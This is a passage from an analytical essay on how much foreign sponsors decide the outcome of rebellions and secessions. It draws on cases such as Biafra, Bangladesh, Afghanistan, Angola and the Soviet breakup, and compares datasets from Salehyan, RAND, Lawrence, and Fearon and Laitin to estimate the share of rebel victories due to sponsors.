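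Most African governments also supported Nigeria. Any new state takes territory from an existing one, and governments often worry that secession in one region will spread to another, according to E-International Relations' *The State of Secession in International Politics*. African governments had particular reason to worry because most of them ruled mixed populations inside borders Europeans had drawn. Biafra came close to collapse in the autumn of 1968, and the French weapons probably kept it fighting for about another year. They were never enough to break the blockade, so their main effect may have been to prolong the famine.

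The partition of British India in 1947 created Pakistan as two territories about 1,600 kilometres apart, with India between them. Just over half its people lived in the east, and most of them spoke Bengali. In December 1970 the Awami League, which wanted wide autonomy for the east, won an outright majority in the national assembly. The military government, based in the west, would not let the party take office, and on 25 March 1971 the army began killing students, politicians and Hindus in Dhaka. The League's surviving leaders declared independence.

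India gave these leaders everything on the list of supplies, and sanctuary. It let them run a government in exile from Calcutta, and it trained and armed tens of thousands of guerrillas in camps along the border. By India's count, about ten million refugees crossed into India. In August India signed a treaty of friendship with the Soviet Union, which made China less likely to attack in support of Pakistan. Indian units were fighting inside East Pakistan by late November, and after Pakistan bombed Indian airfields on 3 December, India launched a full invasion. It recognised Bangladesh on 6 December. The next day the UN General Assembly voted 104 to 11 for a ceasefire and the withdrawal of troops, while Soviet vetoes kept the Security Council from ordering one. The Pakistani forces in Dhaka surrendered on 16 December.

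On that day only India and Bhutan recognised Bangladesh, and other governments did so once it had won. More governments had recognised Biafra, which still lost. China, Pakistan's ally, vetoed Bangladesh's entry to the United Nations in 1972, and Bangladesh joined in 1974, after Pakistan had accepted its independence.

India's army was the largest difference between the two cases, but there were others. The Nigerian army could march into Biafra, while Pakistan had to supply its garrison by sea or air around the southern tip of India, because India had closed its airspace to Pakistani flights. Biafra contained several million people from smaller ethnic groups, many of whom did not want to live in an Igbo-led state, and the federal government had offered them states of their own three days before Ojukwu declared independence. East Pakistan was far more united. Its guerrillas were ambushing convoys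 and blowing up bridges by the summer, and it is hard to see how the Pakistani army could have held down some seventy million people indefinitely. India probably shortened the war from several years to nine months, but it is much less certain that its intervention changed who won.

### Recognition by the great powers

The American political scientist Bridget Coggins thinks that foreign governments decide the outcome of secessions more often than this comparison suggests. In *Friends in High Places* (2011), she argued that state leaders use recognition strategically to advance their own interests, and do not simply acknowledge whoever has control on the ground. Using a new dataset of secessionist movements and great-power recognition from 1931 to 2000, she found that politics outside the contested country had important effects on which movements became states.

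According to an article on InsideSources, a site that publishes opinion pieces, Coggins's dataset covers 259 movements. Of these, 56 (about 22 per cent) had succeeded by the end of 2000, either by winning a war of independence or by becoming full members of the United Nations. But Coggins (2017), in *How Do States Respond to Secession?*, reports that about two-thirds of those who demanded independence between 1931 and 2002 eventually got it. The two figures cannot both describe the same 259 movements. Two-thirds of 259 is about 173, but the United Nations gained only 138 members between its founding and the end of 2000, including old countries that joined late, such as Sweden, Spain and Japan. The lower figure is safer, though it depends on what the article counts as a success.

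Coggins argues that foreign governments are more likely to favour a new state if they expect it to weaken an enemy or strengthen a friend. Governments with separatists of their own are reluctant to support anyone else's, and she names Russia and China as recent examples. Strong states also dislike acting alone, because their peers might ostracise them, and they often prefer to leave borders as they are. When the strongest states agree, for or against a movement, their position is decisive; otherwise, the outcome depends on events inside the contested country.

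Both secessions above fit this rule. Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on backing Nigeria, the United States never recognised Biafra, and France would not go beyond secret arms deliveries. The great powers split over Bangladesh, with the Soviet Union backing India and the United States and China backing Pakistan, so the fighting decided the outcome. But two cases are too few to test the rule, and it is easy to find "agreement" among the powers once the outcome is known.

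In a review reposted by the USC US-China Institute, the political scientist Ryan Griffiths found the argument of Coggins's 2014 book, which uses the same data, persuasive. But he writes that in most of the successful cases the home state had permitted independence, and recognition followed as a matter of course. The remaining question is why the home state permitted it. Griffiths admits that foreign pressure can be part of the reason, and in those cases recognition matters earlier and less visibly than the formal announcements suggest.

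The answer also depends on what counts as a break-up. Coggins explains how territories become accepted as states, which is almost the same as being recognised by other states. But a regime can lose a province that no other state recognises. Griffiths gives the example of Somaliland, which declared independence from Somalia in 1991 and governed itself for more than thirty years before any member of the United Nations recognised it. It missed out on loans, treaties and a vote, but Somalia had still lost it. Recognition therefore probably matters less for whether a regime breaks up than for how well the separate parts fare afterwards.

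### The Afghan mujahideen and UNITA

During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union could not fight each other without risking nuclear war, so they paid others to fight. Afghanistan was the most expensive American effort. In July 1979 President Carter approved a small package of non-lethal aid for the mujahideen, rural rebels who were defeating the country's communist government. Soviet troops invaded that December to rescue the government, and the CIA began to buy the rebels weapons, many of them Chinese or Egyptian copies of Soviet designs, to hide where the money came from. The CIA delivered the weapons to Pakistan's military intelligence service, which distributed them and gave the largest share to Islamist parties it hoped to control. Saudi Arabia roughly matched the American money. Annual American spending rose from tens of millions of dollars to more than $600 million in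 1987. From September 1986 the aid included Stinger missiles, which one person could fire at a helicopter from the shoulder.

Pakistan also gave the rebels sanctuary. They lived, trained and left their families among some three million Afghan refugees across the border, where Soviet forces could raid them but not stay.

More than 14,000 Soviet soldiers died before the last troops left in February 1989. The United States had imposed heavy losses on its rival without losing soldiers of its own. Pakistan got American aid, American patience with its nuclear weapons programme and influence over several Afghan parties. Some American officials credited the Stingers with the Soviet withdrawal, but the missiles came too late to start the change of policy. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had called the war a "bleeding wound" in February 1986, seven months before a Stinger first hit a target,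 and his Politburo resolved to get out that November. The earlier weapons and the Pakistani sanctuary, which kept the war going for six years until a new Soviet leader tired of it, are a much more likely cause.

Angola became independent from Portugal in November 1975, in the middle of a war between three movements. The MPLA, with Soviet weapons and Cuban troops, held the capital and became the government. UNITA, under Jonas Savimbi, retreated to the remote south-east. It survived there with help from South Africa, which sent weapons, fuel, aircraft and at times whole battalions. The US Congress banned covert aid in 1976 and lifted the ban in 1985, and from 1986 the CIA supplied UNITA with Stinger missiles and other weapons worth tens of millions of dollars a year.

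South Africa, which then ruled Namibia, wanted to keep Namibian guerrillas away from the border and get the Cubans out of the region. The Reagan administration also wanted the Cubans out. In December 1988, Cuba agreed to withdraw its soldiers, about 50,000 by then, and South Africa agreed to leave Namibia and stop helping UNITA, which had no seat at the talks. UNITA's sponsors had treated it much as Rome treated Vonones, although Savimbi, unlike Vonones, had an army and a large piece of Angola, and the Americans kept supplying him for a few more years.

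### When the aid stopped

Sponsors usually help rebels who already have some chance of success, so comparing rebels with and without a sponsor can mislead. The end of a rivalry is a cleaner test, because the sponsor withdraws for reasons unrelated to the rebels' chances, and we can see how the rebels it was funding do afterward.

The CIA began training Tibetan fighters in 1957, the year after a revolt against Chinese rule broke out in eastern Tibet. It flew out several hundred of them, most to a camp in the Colorado mountains, and parachuted some back with radios and rifles. Chinese troops killed or captured most of the men it dropped. From 1960 the effort was based in Mustang, a strip of Nepal that juts into Tibet, and about 2,000 men raided across the border from there. The programme cost about $1.7 million a year, including half a million for the guerrillas in Nepal, according to an American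 memorandum of January 1964. The United States never recognised Tibet as independent.

The CIA decided to end its support for the Mustang force in 1969. The American opening to China, which exiles have often blamed, was at most part of the reason, since Henry Kissinger's secret trip to Beijing came two years later. The raids had already dwindled. The guerrillas stayed in Mustang on their remaining money until 1974, when the Nepalese government, under pressure from China, sent its army to disarm them. The Dalai Lama recorded a message asking them to give up, and most did. Their commander tried to reach India and died in a Nepalese ambush. Losing American money weakened the force, but it held on until it lost its sanctuary in Nepal. China had crushed the revolt inside Tibet by the early 1960s, while the American aid was still arriving. The Tibetan case shows how much the exile army depended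 on outside support, but it gives no reason to think that more years of the same aid would have freed Tibet.

The years from 1989 to 1992 offer a larger test, because the Soviet Union cut off governments and rebels on several continents and the United States lost interest in many of its own clients. In *International System and Technologies of Rebellion*, Kalyvas and Balcells (2010) followed the guerrilla wars under way at the time. Four ended as a direct result of these changes, in El Salvador, Guatemala, Nicaragua and Mozambique. The wars in Afghanistan, Angola and Somalia continued in a different form. Those in Cambodia, Peru and Colombia continued as guerrilla wars, which Kalyvas and Balcells attribute to the rebels' reliance on domestic resources. That explanation fits Peru and Colombia well but Cambodia less well, since the Khmer Rouge relied on Chinese weapons and Thai sanctuary through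 the 1980s and turned to selling gems and timber when China stopped supplying them.

UNITA also found another income, from selling diamonds, which funded its war. Savimbi lost the first round of a presidential election in September 1992, rejected the result and went back to war. His army took several cities from a government that had itself lost Soviet support, and the war ended only after government soldiers killed him in February 2002. Rebels' survival after a sponsor leaves seems to depend largely on whether they have something to sell.

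Most of the research by Kalyvas and Balcells concerns types of civil war. They sorted 147 civil wars that began between 1944 and 2004, each with at least 1,000 deaths, by the weapons the two sides used in the first year. In a conventional war, both sides have artillery and armour. In an irregular war, which is what most people mean by guerrilla war, rebels with light weapons fight a government with heavy ones. In a symmetric non-conventional war, neither side has heavy weapons, as when militias fight over a collapsed state.

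| Type of civil war | Began 1944–90 | Began 1991–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 28 (28%) | 22 (48%) |
| Irregular | 67 (66%) | 12 (26%) |
| Symmetric non-conventional | 6 (6%) | 12 (26%) |
| All | 101 | 46 |

The change remains after controlling for national income, terrain and whether the war was ethnic. With those held at their averages, the chance that a given civil war was irregular fell from 66 to 27 per cent when the Cold War ended. Kalyvas and Balcells attribute this to the loss of superpower support. Soviet help for rebels included guns, training camps, universities and contacts with other revolutionaries. It also came with a doctrine of rural war, developed by Mao, and a belief that revolution was bound to win. The United States meanwhile armed and trained friendly governments. Both sides of many civil wars got stronger, but on this account the rebels gained more, because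 they went from too weak to fight at all to strong enough to fight as guerrillas. After 1991 many would-be rebels were again too weak to fight.

Some governments weakened too. Weak states in Africa had relied on superpower money, and without it their armies decayed until lightly armed militias could fight them. In Somalia the national army collapsed after American funding ended, and the war became a fight among militias. The rise in conventional wars has less to do with sponsors. Ten of the twelve civil wars in new post-communist states were conventional, because the armies of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up and left tanks and artillery to the rival factions.

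The study provides limited evidence about the effect of sponsors, for two reasons. Its main variable is the date, before or after the end of 1990, and not the amount of aid that anyone received, so it can't separate the effect of aid from everything else that changed around 1991. It also confirms an earlier finding by James Fearon and David Laitin that the end of the Cold War had no measurable effect on how likely civil wars were to start. If superpower sponsorship had been the main cause of civil war, its disappearance should have made new wars less likely. Two effects may have cancelled out, with fewer rebels able to fight and more governments unable to stop them, and the shift between types of war is some evidence for this. The study also suggests that governments were more likely to win irregular wars, the kind that Cold War aid encouraged, than the other two kinds.

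### Regimes that lived on a sponsor

Mohammad Najibullah's government in Afghanistan shows how much a regime can depend on its sponsor. When the last Soviet troops left in February 1989, American intelligence expected the government to fall within months. That spring the mujahideen, with Pakistani encouragement, attacked the city of Jalalabad but failed to take it. Moscow kept sending weapons, fuel, food and cash worth billions of dollars a year. Najibullah used the cash to pay militias that had no other strong reason to fight for him, including a large one in the north under Abdul Rashid Dostum.

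In September 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop arming both sides in Afghanistan from 1 January 1992. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed, and its other supplies had stopped too. Dostum changed sides in the following months, and the mujahideen entered Kabul in April. Najibullah's government had survived for more than three years after Soviet soldiers left, but it fell within four months of losing Soviet supplies. It still had tanks and aircraft, but it could not fuel them or pay the men who had kept the roads open. The mujahideen lost American weapons on the same day that the government lost Soviet ones, but they still had help from Pakistan and Saudi Arabia and needed less, because guerrillas, unlike a government, can stop fighting for a season.

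Ethiopia also lost a province after its government lost a foreign sponsor. Eritrean rebels had been fighting for independence since 1961, with sanctuary in Sudan and occasional Arab money but no superpower behind them for most of that time. From 1977 the Soviet Union gave the Ethiopian government weapons worth billions of dollars, which helped to hold the state together and let Mengistu Haile Mariam build one of the largest armies in Africa. The Eritreans held out, armed largely with captured weapons, and in 1988 they destroyed a major Ethiopian garrison at Afabet. The army was therefore already in trouble when Gorbachev declined to renew the arms agreement. Mengistu fled in May 1991, the Eritreans took their capital, Asmara, days later, and Eritrea became independent in 1993 after a referendum that the new Ethiopian government accepted.

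The communist governments of Eastern Europe had depended on Moscow's promise to send troops, as it had done in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Once Gorbachev made it clear that he would not send them again, nearly all of those governments fell within months in 1989.

These cases complicate the argument that revolts need sponsors. A list of rebels who won with foreign help leaves out the revolts that failed or never started because a foreign power was funding the government. Kalyvas and Balcells point out that American aid went mainly to governments, while Soviet aid to rebels was more common. Without outside powers, some rebels and some regimes would therefore have lost. But the regimes that needed a sponsor were weak, and a regime strong enough to rule everyone would presumably not need one.

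### The Soviet Union

The Soviet Union, the largest state to break up in the second half of the twentieth century, had nuclear weapons, millions of soldiers and a large secret police. It broke up with hardly any foreign backing and against the stated wishes of the United States, its main rival and the power best placed to sponsor its separatists. No foreign government armed the Soviet republics or sheltered a rebel army on their behalf. Lithuania declared independence in March 1990, and the United States did not recognise its new government for almost eighteen months. On 1 August 1991 President George H. W. Bush told the Ukrainian parliament in Kyiv that Americans would not aid people who promoted a "suicidal nationalism based upon ethnic hatred". He wanted Gorbachev to stay in office and a single government to control the nuclear weapons. Less than three weeks later, Soviet officials who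 opposed Gorbachev's reforms tried to seize power and failed, which wrecked what authority the central government had left. Ukraine declared independence on 24 August, and more than 90 per cent of voters approved it on 1 December. Russia's own role was decisive, because its elected president, Boris Yeltsin, preferred to govern it without Gorbachev above him. The breakup produced fourteen states besides Russia. If Coggins's dataset includes them all, they make up a quarter of the 56 successes.

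The West also put pressure on the Soviet Union in ways other than sponsorship, meaning money, arms, troops or shelter for rebels. The United States never accepted the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states in 1940, and for fifty years it let their old diplomats keep their legations open, a form of recognition. Competition with the West made the Soviet Union spend a very large share of its income on weapons. Above all, Soviet citizens and officials could see that people in the West lived better, and by the late 1980s many of them had stopped believing that their own system would catch up. Historians disagree about how much weight to give this visible alternative beside falling oil prices, Gorbachev's reforms and nationalism in the republics. A regime that closed off only sponsorship would still have been exposed to the other pressures that broke the Soviet Union.

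The order of recognition in 1991 supports Griffiths. Yeltsin's Russia recognised Ukraine the day after the referendum. The United States did so on 25 December, the day Gorbachev resigned.

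## How often do rebels have foreign sponsors, and how much does it improve their chances?

Famous revolts are a poor sample because historians write more about the American Revolution, which won with French help, than about sponsored revolts that failed, and they write least about rebels unknown abroad. Political scientists have tried to avoid this bias by listing every rebel group or civil war in a given period, recording which rebels had foreign help, and checking how each war ended. Their estimates of a sponsor's effect range from hardly any difference to making victory several times more likely.

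### Why a government hands a war to rebels

*The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations* (Salehyan 2010) treats the sponsor as a principal and the rebels as its agent, hired to do a job that the principal cannot fully monitor. A government that wants to hurt a neighbour can send its own army, or it can arm and shelter the neighbour's rebels. Rebels cost less than an army and know the country better, but they have their own aims, so the sponsor gives up some control over the war.

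Salehyan describes two ways that sponsoring rebels can go wrong. A sponsor may know little about the rebels before it starts paying them, so it may pick people who are incompetent or unreliable (adverse selection). Once it is paying them, they may do things it doesn't want (agency slack). A sponsor can limit these problems by training the rebels, putting its own officers among them, or keeping them in camps on its territory, where it can punish disobedience. Sponsors don't always do this. The United States trained Syrian rebels and put its own people on the ground with them, but it mostly just paid the Contras, who fought Nicaragua's left-wing government in the 1980s.

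The rebels face a similar choice. With a sponsor, they get more money and weapons but lose some freedom to decide how to fight and when to stop. For example, UNITA's sponsors made a deal with Cuba in 1988 without including it.

Salehyan also separates delegation from intervention. In an intervention, an outside government joins a civil war that started for domestic reasons. In delegation, the quarrel between the two governments shapes the war from the beginning. His clearest example of delegation is southern Africa, where Mozambique supported the African National Congress against South Africa's white government, and South Africa supported the Renamo rebels in Mozambique. By all accounts, he writes, Renamo was viable only because of outside support. If many civil wars are like that one, taking sponsors away would prevent some revolts as well as making others fail. He doesn't count how many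 wars belong to each type.

He wrote partly to correct other researchers, who had mostly studied wars between states using a dataset of threats and clashes between national armies. When he wrote, the dataset listed no disputes between Iran and Israel, although Iran was arming Hezbollah and Hamas. (The two countries began to strike each other directly in 2024.) The dataset listed one dispute between Nicaragua and El Salvador, a minor fishing quarrel in 1997, although Nicaragua had armed Salvadoran rebels for much of the 1980s.

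With two colleagues, Salehyan then tested which rebels get help. Salehyan, Gleditsch and Cunningham (2011), in *Explaining External Support for Insurgent Groups*, used data recorded group by group instead of war by war, so that two rebel groups fighting the same government could differ. They treated sponsorship as a bargain that needs both sides to agree: a state has to offer help, and the group has to accept it with the conditions attached. They found sponsorship more likely in four circumstances:

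- when the group was moderately strong
- when it had a constituency in other countries, such as people of the same ethnicity
- when its government had an international rival
- when its government was itself receiving foreign help

Sponsorship is most common among groups of middling strength because both sides have to agree to it. A very weak group is a bad investment, so few states make an offer. A very strong group can do without the money and has little reason to take orders, so it may turn an offer down. Salehyan's theory predicts the effect of rivalry, and Rome and Persia would have fitted it well. The fourth result probably reflects outside powers balancing each other, with one arming the rebels because another is arming the government. Sponsored rebels therefore tend to face sponsored governments, which matters when comparing how often rebels win with and without sponsors.

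### Counting sponsored rebels

The data behind Salehyan's work cover 285 rebel groups that fought between 1946 and 2003. Of these, 134 (47 per cent) had an explicit or widely accepted link with a foreign government. Another 30 had an alleged link, and including them raises the share to 58 per cent. Sixty-six countries sponsored at least one group. Most sponsors gave arms or money. Foreign governments sent troops to fight beside the rebels in only 20 cases, as Vietnam did in Cambodia in 1978. In an average year, about 15 per cent of the world's states faced a rebellion with a known foreign sponsor.

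San-Akca (2019), in *Large-N Analysis in the Study of Conflict*, describes a larger collection, the Dangerous Companions Project, which covers 454 armed groups that fought governments after the Second World War. She first reports that almost 60 per cent of the groups received support from outside states, but later gives the figure as 234 groups, or almost 52 per cent, without explaining the difference. The higher figure may include some groups that chose to operate in a foreign country without its government's deliberate help, which the project records separately from groups that governments deliberately helped.

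The share also depends on whether one counts groups, conflicts or states. San-Akca reports that 62 per cent of internal conflicts had outside interveners, and that 78 of the 104 states that faced armed groups, or 75 per cent, faced at least one with a foreign sponsor. These figures are higher than the share of groups with sponsors because a single sponsored group is enough for a whole conflict or state to be counted.

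The Uppsala dataset has a stricter rule than San-Akca's and counts only deliberate help. Meier lists unconfirmed allegations separately and leaves them out of the summary versions of the data. The dataset includes only conflicts in which fighting between a government and at least one opponent killed at least 25 people in a year. *External support in armed conflicts* (Meier, Karlén and colleagues, 2023), the article that introduces the dataset, reports that between 1975 and 2017 the number of outside supporters grew dramatically, a larger share of them helped governments, and sending troops became the most common kind of help. Part of the growth may come from how the dataset counts coalitions. When many countries join one operation, each gets its own entry, so a single decision can add many supporters.

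The change is larger over a longer period. Grauer and Tierney (2018), in *The Arsenal of Insurrection*, found that a rebel group's chance of getting foreign aid rose from about one in five to about four in five over the last two centuries. The sponsors also changed, from great powers to smaller states and then to non-state actors such as other armed groups. Grauer and Tierney attribute the rise to competition between great powers, the spread of the idea that nations have a right to rule themselves, and globalisation. They trace this explanation through revolts in Algeria since the 1830s. Their figure of four in five is higher than the other estimates, probably because they include sponsors that aren't states.

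For *Civil war termination* (2008), Fearon and Laitin drew 30 civil wars at random from a list of those fought since the 1950s and read histories of each, looking for foreign help that mattered militarily. Two of the wars involved separate rebellions with different aims, which makes 32 conflicts. At least one side had such help in 25 conflicts (78 per cent), and the rebels had it in 21 (66 per cent). An earlier study by Patrick Regan found foreign military or economic help to either side in 64 per cent of 140 conflicts.

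| Who counted | What they counted | Share with foreign help |
|---|---|---|
| Salehyan | 285 rebel groups, 1946–2003 | 47%, or 58% with alleged links |
| San-Akca | 454 armed groups since 1945 | 52% or almost 60% |
| San-Akca | Internal conflicts since 1945 | 62% |
| Fearon and Laitin | 32 randomly chosen conflicts | 66% (rebels), 78% (either side) |
| Grauer and Tierney | Rebel groups over two centuries | About 20%, rising to about 80% |

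A reasonable estimate is that a little over half of rebel groups since 1945 have had foreign sponsors, or about 60 per cent as a round figure.

The M23 movement in eastern Congo is among the best-documented recent cases. Mutineers from the Congolese army formed it in 2012 and took Goma, the region's largest city, that November. UN investigators reported that Rwanda was arming the group and sending it recruits, and several donors suspended aid to Rwanda. A year later the Congolese army, with help from a UN combat brigade, defeated M23, and its survivors fled to Uganda and Rwanda. They returned in late 2021. By 2024 UN investigators estimated that 3,000 to 4,000 Rwandan soldiers were operating alongside them, and in January 2025 M23 took Goma again. Rwanda has denied supporting the group. Congo and Rwanda signed a peace agreement in June 2025, but the fighting went on. M23 did well when Rwandan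 help was strong and lost when it weakened. But the UN brigade arrived in the same months, so we can't tell how much of the 2013 defeat came from the loss of Rwandan help.

### Do sponsored rebels win more often?

In RAND's *How Insurgencies End* (2010), Ben Connable and Martin Libicki studied 89 insurgencies. Among the wars with a clear winner, insurgents with a state sponsor won two for every one they lost, while insurgents without a sponsor won 3 and lost 18. When a sponsor had withdrawn completely, insurgents won only one for every four they lost. Connable and Libicki call the effect of withdrawal one of the study's most statistically robust findings, though they warn that their findings are correlations and may not show causes.

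They also counted how insurgents did with and without sanctuary:

| Outcome | No sanctuary | Involuntary sanctuary | Voluntary sanctuary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government won | 13 | 3 | 12 |
| Mixed | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Government lost | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| Still going on | 8 | 4 | 4 |

Leaving out wars that were unfinished or had mixed outcomes, insurgents won 20 of 32 when a neighbour willingly gave them sanctuary and 3 of 16 when they had none. Sanctuary can also be involuntary, when the host government doesn't want the rebels there but can't get rid of them. Connable and Libicki suspect that the host's willingness matters more than the land, since a government that shelters rebels on purpose usually helps them in other ways too.

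Lawrence (2016) reports the opposite result in *Third-Party Insurgencies*. Christopher Lawrence runs the Dupuy Institute, which analyses historical data on wars. He graded 83 insurgencies, interventions and peacekeeping operations, nearly all since the Second World War, by how much the insurgents relied on outsiders.

| Outcome | Mainly local | Some outside support | Considerable outside support |
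|---|---|---|---|
| Insurgents lost | 11 | 20 | 9 |
| Unclear | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Insurgents won | 7 | 18 | 5 |

Lawrence classed outside support as not applicable in the other two cases, both of which the insurgents lost. He found no correlation between outside support and outcome, whether he used all 83 cases, the 62 that were clearly insurgencies, or the 36 in which insurgents fought a foreign force. If anything, he writes, insurgents with considerable outside support lost more often than mainly local ones.

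Both studies cover roughly the same wars, yet their results differ widely. They seem to agree on how many winning insurgents had outside support but disagree on how many losing ones did. In RAND's sanctuary table the insurgents won 26 wars and lost 28. Removing those without a sponsor, who won 3 and lost 18, leaves 23 wins and 10 losses, close to the two-to-one ratio that RAND reports for sponsored insurgents. In Lawrence's table, insurgents with at least some outside support also won 23 wars, but they lost 29. Lawrence would count a defeated group that once received a few crates of rifles as having some support, while RAND may well have counted it as having no sponsor.

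Either choice is defensible, but RAND's risks making sponsors seem more effective than they were. A researcher who knows that a revolt failed may decide that the help it got was too little to count, but treat the same help as important in a revolt that won. RAND also gives more than one figure for the advantage. In a passage on the Taliban, Connable and Libicki put the odds for insurgents with external support at only slightly better than even.

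The random sample gives a third, very small comparison. Of the 23 conflicts that had ended, by Fearon and Laitin's coding, the rebels won 5 of the 13 in which they had significant foreign help and 2 of the 10 in which they didn't. Fearon and Laitin coded East Timor's struggle against Indonesia, which ended in 1999, as a compromise in one place and a rebel victory in another. Counting it as a victory raises the second figure to 3 of 10. Grauer and Tierney agree with RAND and call foreign support one of the most significant predictors of rebel victory.

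All of these comparisons count a crate of rifles and an army corps as the same kind of support. *Teaching from experience* (2020) looks only at who trained the rebels in the civil wars of 1975 to 2010. Rebels whose trainers had once won as rebels themselves were more likely to get a favourable outcome than rebels with no foreign training or with trainers who had never fought a civil war. If that holds up, a sponsor's experience matters as well as its money, and a poor government that came to power by revolt may be a more useful sponsor than a rich one that didn't.

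### How sponsors lengthen wars and end them

Among wars that began and ended after 1945, the median civil war lasted about seven years and the median war between states lasted less than three months. Fearon and Laitin explain the difference with a simple model. In each period the government has a chance *p*G of winning outright and the rebels have a chance *p*R. Otherwise neither side wins and the war continues, with probability *p* = 1 − *p*G − *p*R. The expected length of the war is then 1/(1 − *p*) periods. If the chance of stalemate is 90 per cent a year, the war lasts ten years on average, and at 95 per cent it lasts twenty.

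In the model, the two sides could save lives by sharing power, but neither trusts the other to keep the bargain. Once one side takes full control, it has a reason to destroy the other, because a beaten opponent who survives may start the war again. Both may therefore prefer to keep fighting until something changes the balance, such as a foreign government joining or leaving.

Fearon and Laitin checked this against their random sample. In 15 of the 23 conflicts that had ended, they judged that a change in foreign help had mattered to how the war ended. Seven of these changes favoured the rebels, because the government lost a sponsor or the rebels gained one. The rebels won five of those conflicts and got a share of power in the other two. Another seven changes favoured the government, which won every time. In the last case, France and Libya stopped supporting the two sides in Chad, and the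 government won. Outsiders were helping to sustain all the wars in the sample that were still going on when Fearon and Laitin wrote in 2008.

Fearon and Laitin checked whether sponsors leave because they see their side losing. They examined 23 cases, including wars that foreign help had kept going as well as those it had helped to end, and judged that in 14 the foreign decision had nothing to do with how the war was going. In six it did, and the other three were mixed. North Yemen is an example of a sponsor leaving because of events elsewhere. Egypt had up to 60,000 troops there protecting a republican government from royalist rebels, whom Saudi Arabia and Britain supported. In 1967 Egypt lost the Six-Day War to Israel and brought its troops home. The president it had protected fell at once, and over the next three years his successor's government came to terms with the royalists.

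Fearon and Laitin wrote their case histories to explain how each war ended, so they would tend to notice changes in foreign help near the end of a war and miss earlier changes that didn't end it. For example, Soviet arms arrived in Ethiopia in the late 1970s, but the war over Eritrea went on for more than ten years.

The kind of help also seems to affect how long a war lasts. A 2017 study by Katherine Sawyer, Kathleen Gallagher Cunningham and William Reed, summarised in Peace Science Digest's *External Support and Civil War Termination*, found that wars were less than half as likely to end when rebels received foreign money as when they received other kinds of help. Sawyer and her colleagues think the reason is uncertainty. A government can guess what a shipment of guns will do for its enemy, but money might be spent on guns or on bribes. The government may therefore overestimate its chances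 and refuse to negotiate, while the rebels can afford to keep fighting.

Wars were shorter when foreign troops fought for the rebels and longer when they fought for the government. A sponsor's army can finish a war, as India's did in East Pakistan, but sponsors may also send troops only when a war looks easy to finish. A statistical comparison can't fully separate these two explanations.

David Cunningham, one of Salehyan's co-authors, argued in 2010 that a state that joins a civil war to pursue its own aims tends to prolong it, because any settlement has to satisfy one more party. Consistent with this, RAND found that insurgencies with more than two parties had longer and more violent endings. Lawrence adds that some sponsors only want to disrupt an opponent or force concessions from it, and a long war that nobody wins can do that.

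### The attributable fraction

In epidemiology, the attributable fraction is the share of a disease's cases that would not occur if nobody were exposed to one of its causes. If the link between sponsors and rebel victory is causal, the same calculation gives the share of rebel victories that would not have happened without sponsors.

Let *f* be the share of revolts with sponsors and RR the relative risk, meaning how many times likelier a sponsored revolt is to win. If a revolt without a sponsor wins with probability *p*, the average over all revolts is *p*(1 − *f*) + *p* × RR × *f*, which simplifies to *p*[1 + *f*(RR − 1)]. Now suppose that the sponsors vanish and every revolt wins with probability *p*. The share of victories that disappears is

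*f*(RR − 1) / (1 + *f*(RR − 1))

Suppose 60 of 100 revolts have sponsors (*f* = 0.6), and a sponsor doubles a revolt's chance of winning from 20 to 40 per cent (RR = 2). Then 8 of the 40 unsponsored revolts win and 24 of the 60 sponsored ones do, for 32 victories in all. Without sponsors, 20 of the 100 would win, so 12 of the 32 victories, or 37.5 per cent, are due to sponsors.

The doubling in that example is only an illustration. The studies above allow several estimates of RR, using in each case the wars that had a result:

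| Source of the estimate | Sponsored rebels who won | Unsponsored rebels who won | RR | Attributable fraction (*f* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, two-to-one ratio | 67% | 14% | 4.7 | 69% |
| RAND, odds just better than even | about 50% | 14% | about 3.5 | about 60% |
| Fearon and Laitin, East Timor as a compromise | 38% | 20% | 1.9 | 36% |
| Fearon and Laitin, East Timor as a rebel win | 38% | 30% | 1.3 | 14% |
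| Lawrence, some or considerable support | 44% | 39% | 1.1 | 8% |

The fraction ranges from 8 to 69 per cent, and it depends much less on *f* than on RR. With RR at 2, it is 32 per cent if 47 per cent of rebels have sponsors and 44 per cent if 80 per cent do. The datasets differ on how many rebels have foreign help, but this matters less than the uncertainty about how many unsponsored rebels win. That number rests on very few victories, 3 in RAND's data and 7 in Lawrence's, so reclassifying two or three wars would change the result substantially.

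A fair guess is that foreign sponsors made possible about a third of rebel victories since 1945. RAND's figure is probably too high because of how it treats the losers. Lawrence's may be too low because he counts any outside support, however small, so help that made no difference dilutes the measured effect of help that did.

### Why the calculation may mislead

Even a precise RR would only measure the association between sponsorship and victory. The true effect may be smaller than the formula suggests, because sponsors tend to pick rebels who already look promising. But research on who gets sponsors shows that the bias can also go the other way. The strongest rebels often manage without a sponsor, which raises the success rate of unsponsored rebels. Sponsored rebels are more likely to face a government that has its own sponsor, which lowers their success rate.

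In RAND's figures, governments that received foreign troops or air support had no better record than governments that received no significant help. This doesn't show that foreign troops are useless, because governments that are winning rarely need them, and the ones that get them are mostly in trouble already.

The formula also assumes that without sponsors the sponsored rebels would win as often as the unsponsored ones do now. They might win more often, because they would look for other resources, as UNITA did with diamonds. Besides diasporas, Byman and colleagues list refugees and other guerrilla groups as occasional helpers. San-Akca writes that armed groups adapted over time to the loss of superpower sponsors.

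Some rebels find sanctuary inside their own country, which Connable and Libicki, in their RAND study, rate as perhaps as valuable as sanctuary that a neighbour gives willingly. Their example is Anbar province in Iraq, where al Qaeda in Iraq based itself first in the city of Fallujah and then in remote desert and farmland. Fighters also came and went through Syria, but they think the group's defeat in Anbar in 2007 had much more to do with losing its bases there than with anything that happened in Syria. The insurgents hardly needed a sponsor's weapons either, since the old Iraqi army had left munitions scattered across the countryside.

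On the other hand, some of the sponsored revolts might never have started without a sponsor. If South Africa created the war in Mozambique, then without South Africa Renamo would have had no war to fight. In the example of 100 revolts, if none of the 60 sponsored ones had happened, 24 of the 32 victories would disappear, which is 75 per cent of them instead of 37.5. The true figure would lie between the two, depending on how many sponsors started a war and how many joined one. Kalyvas and Balcells found that civil wars began about as often after the Cold War as during it, which suggests that most revolts have domestic causes.

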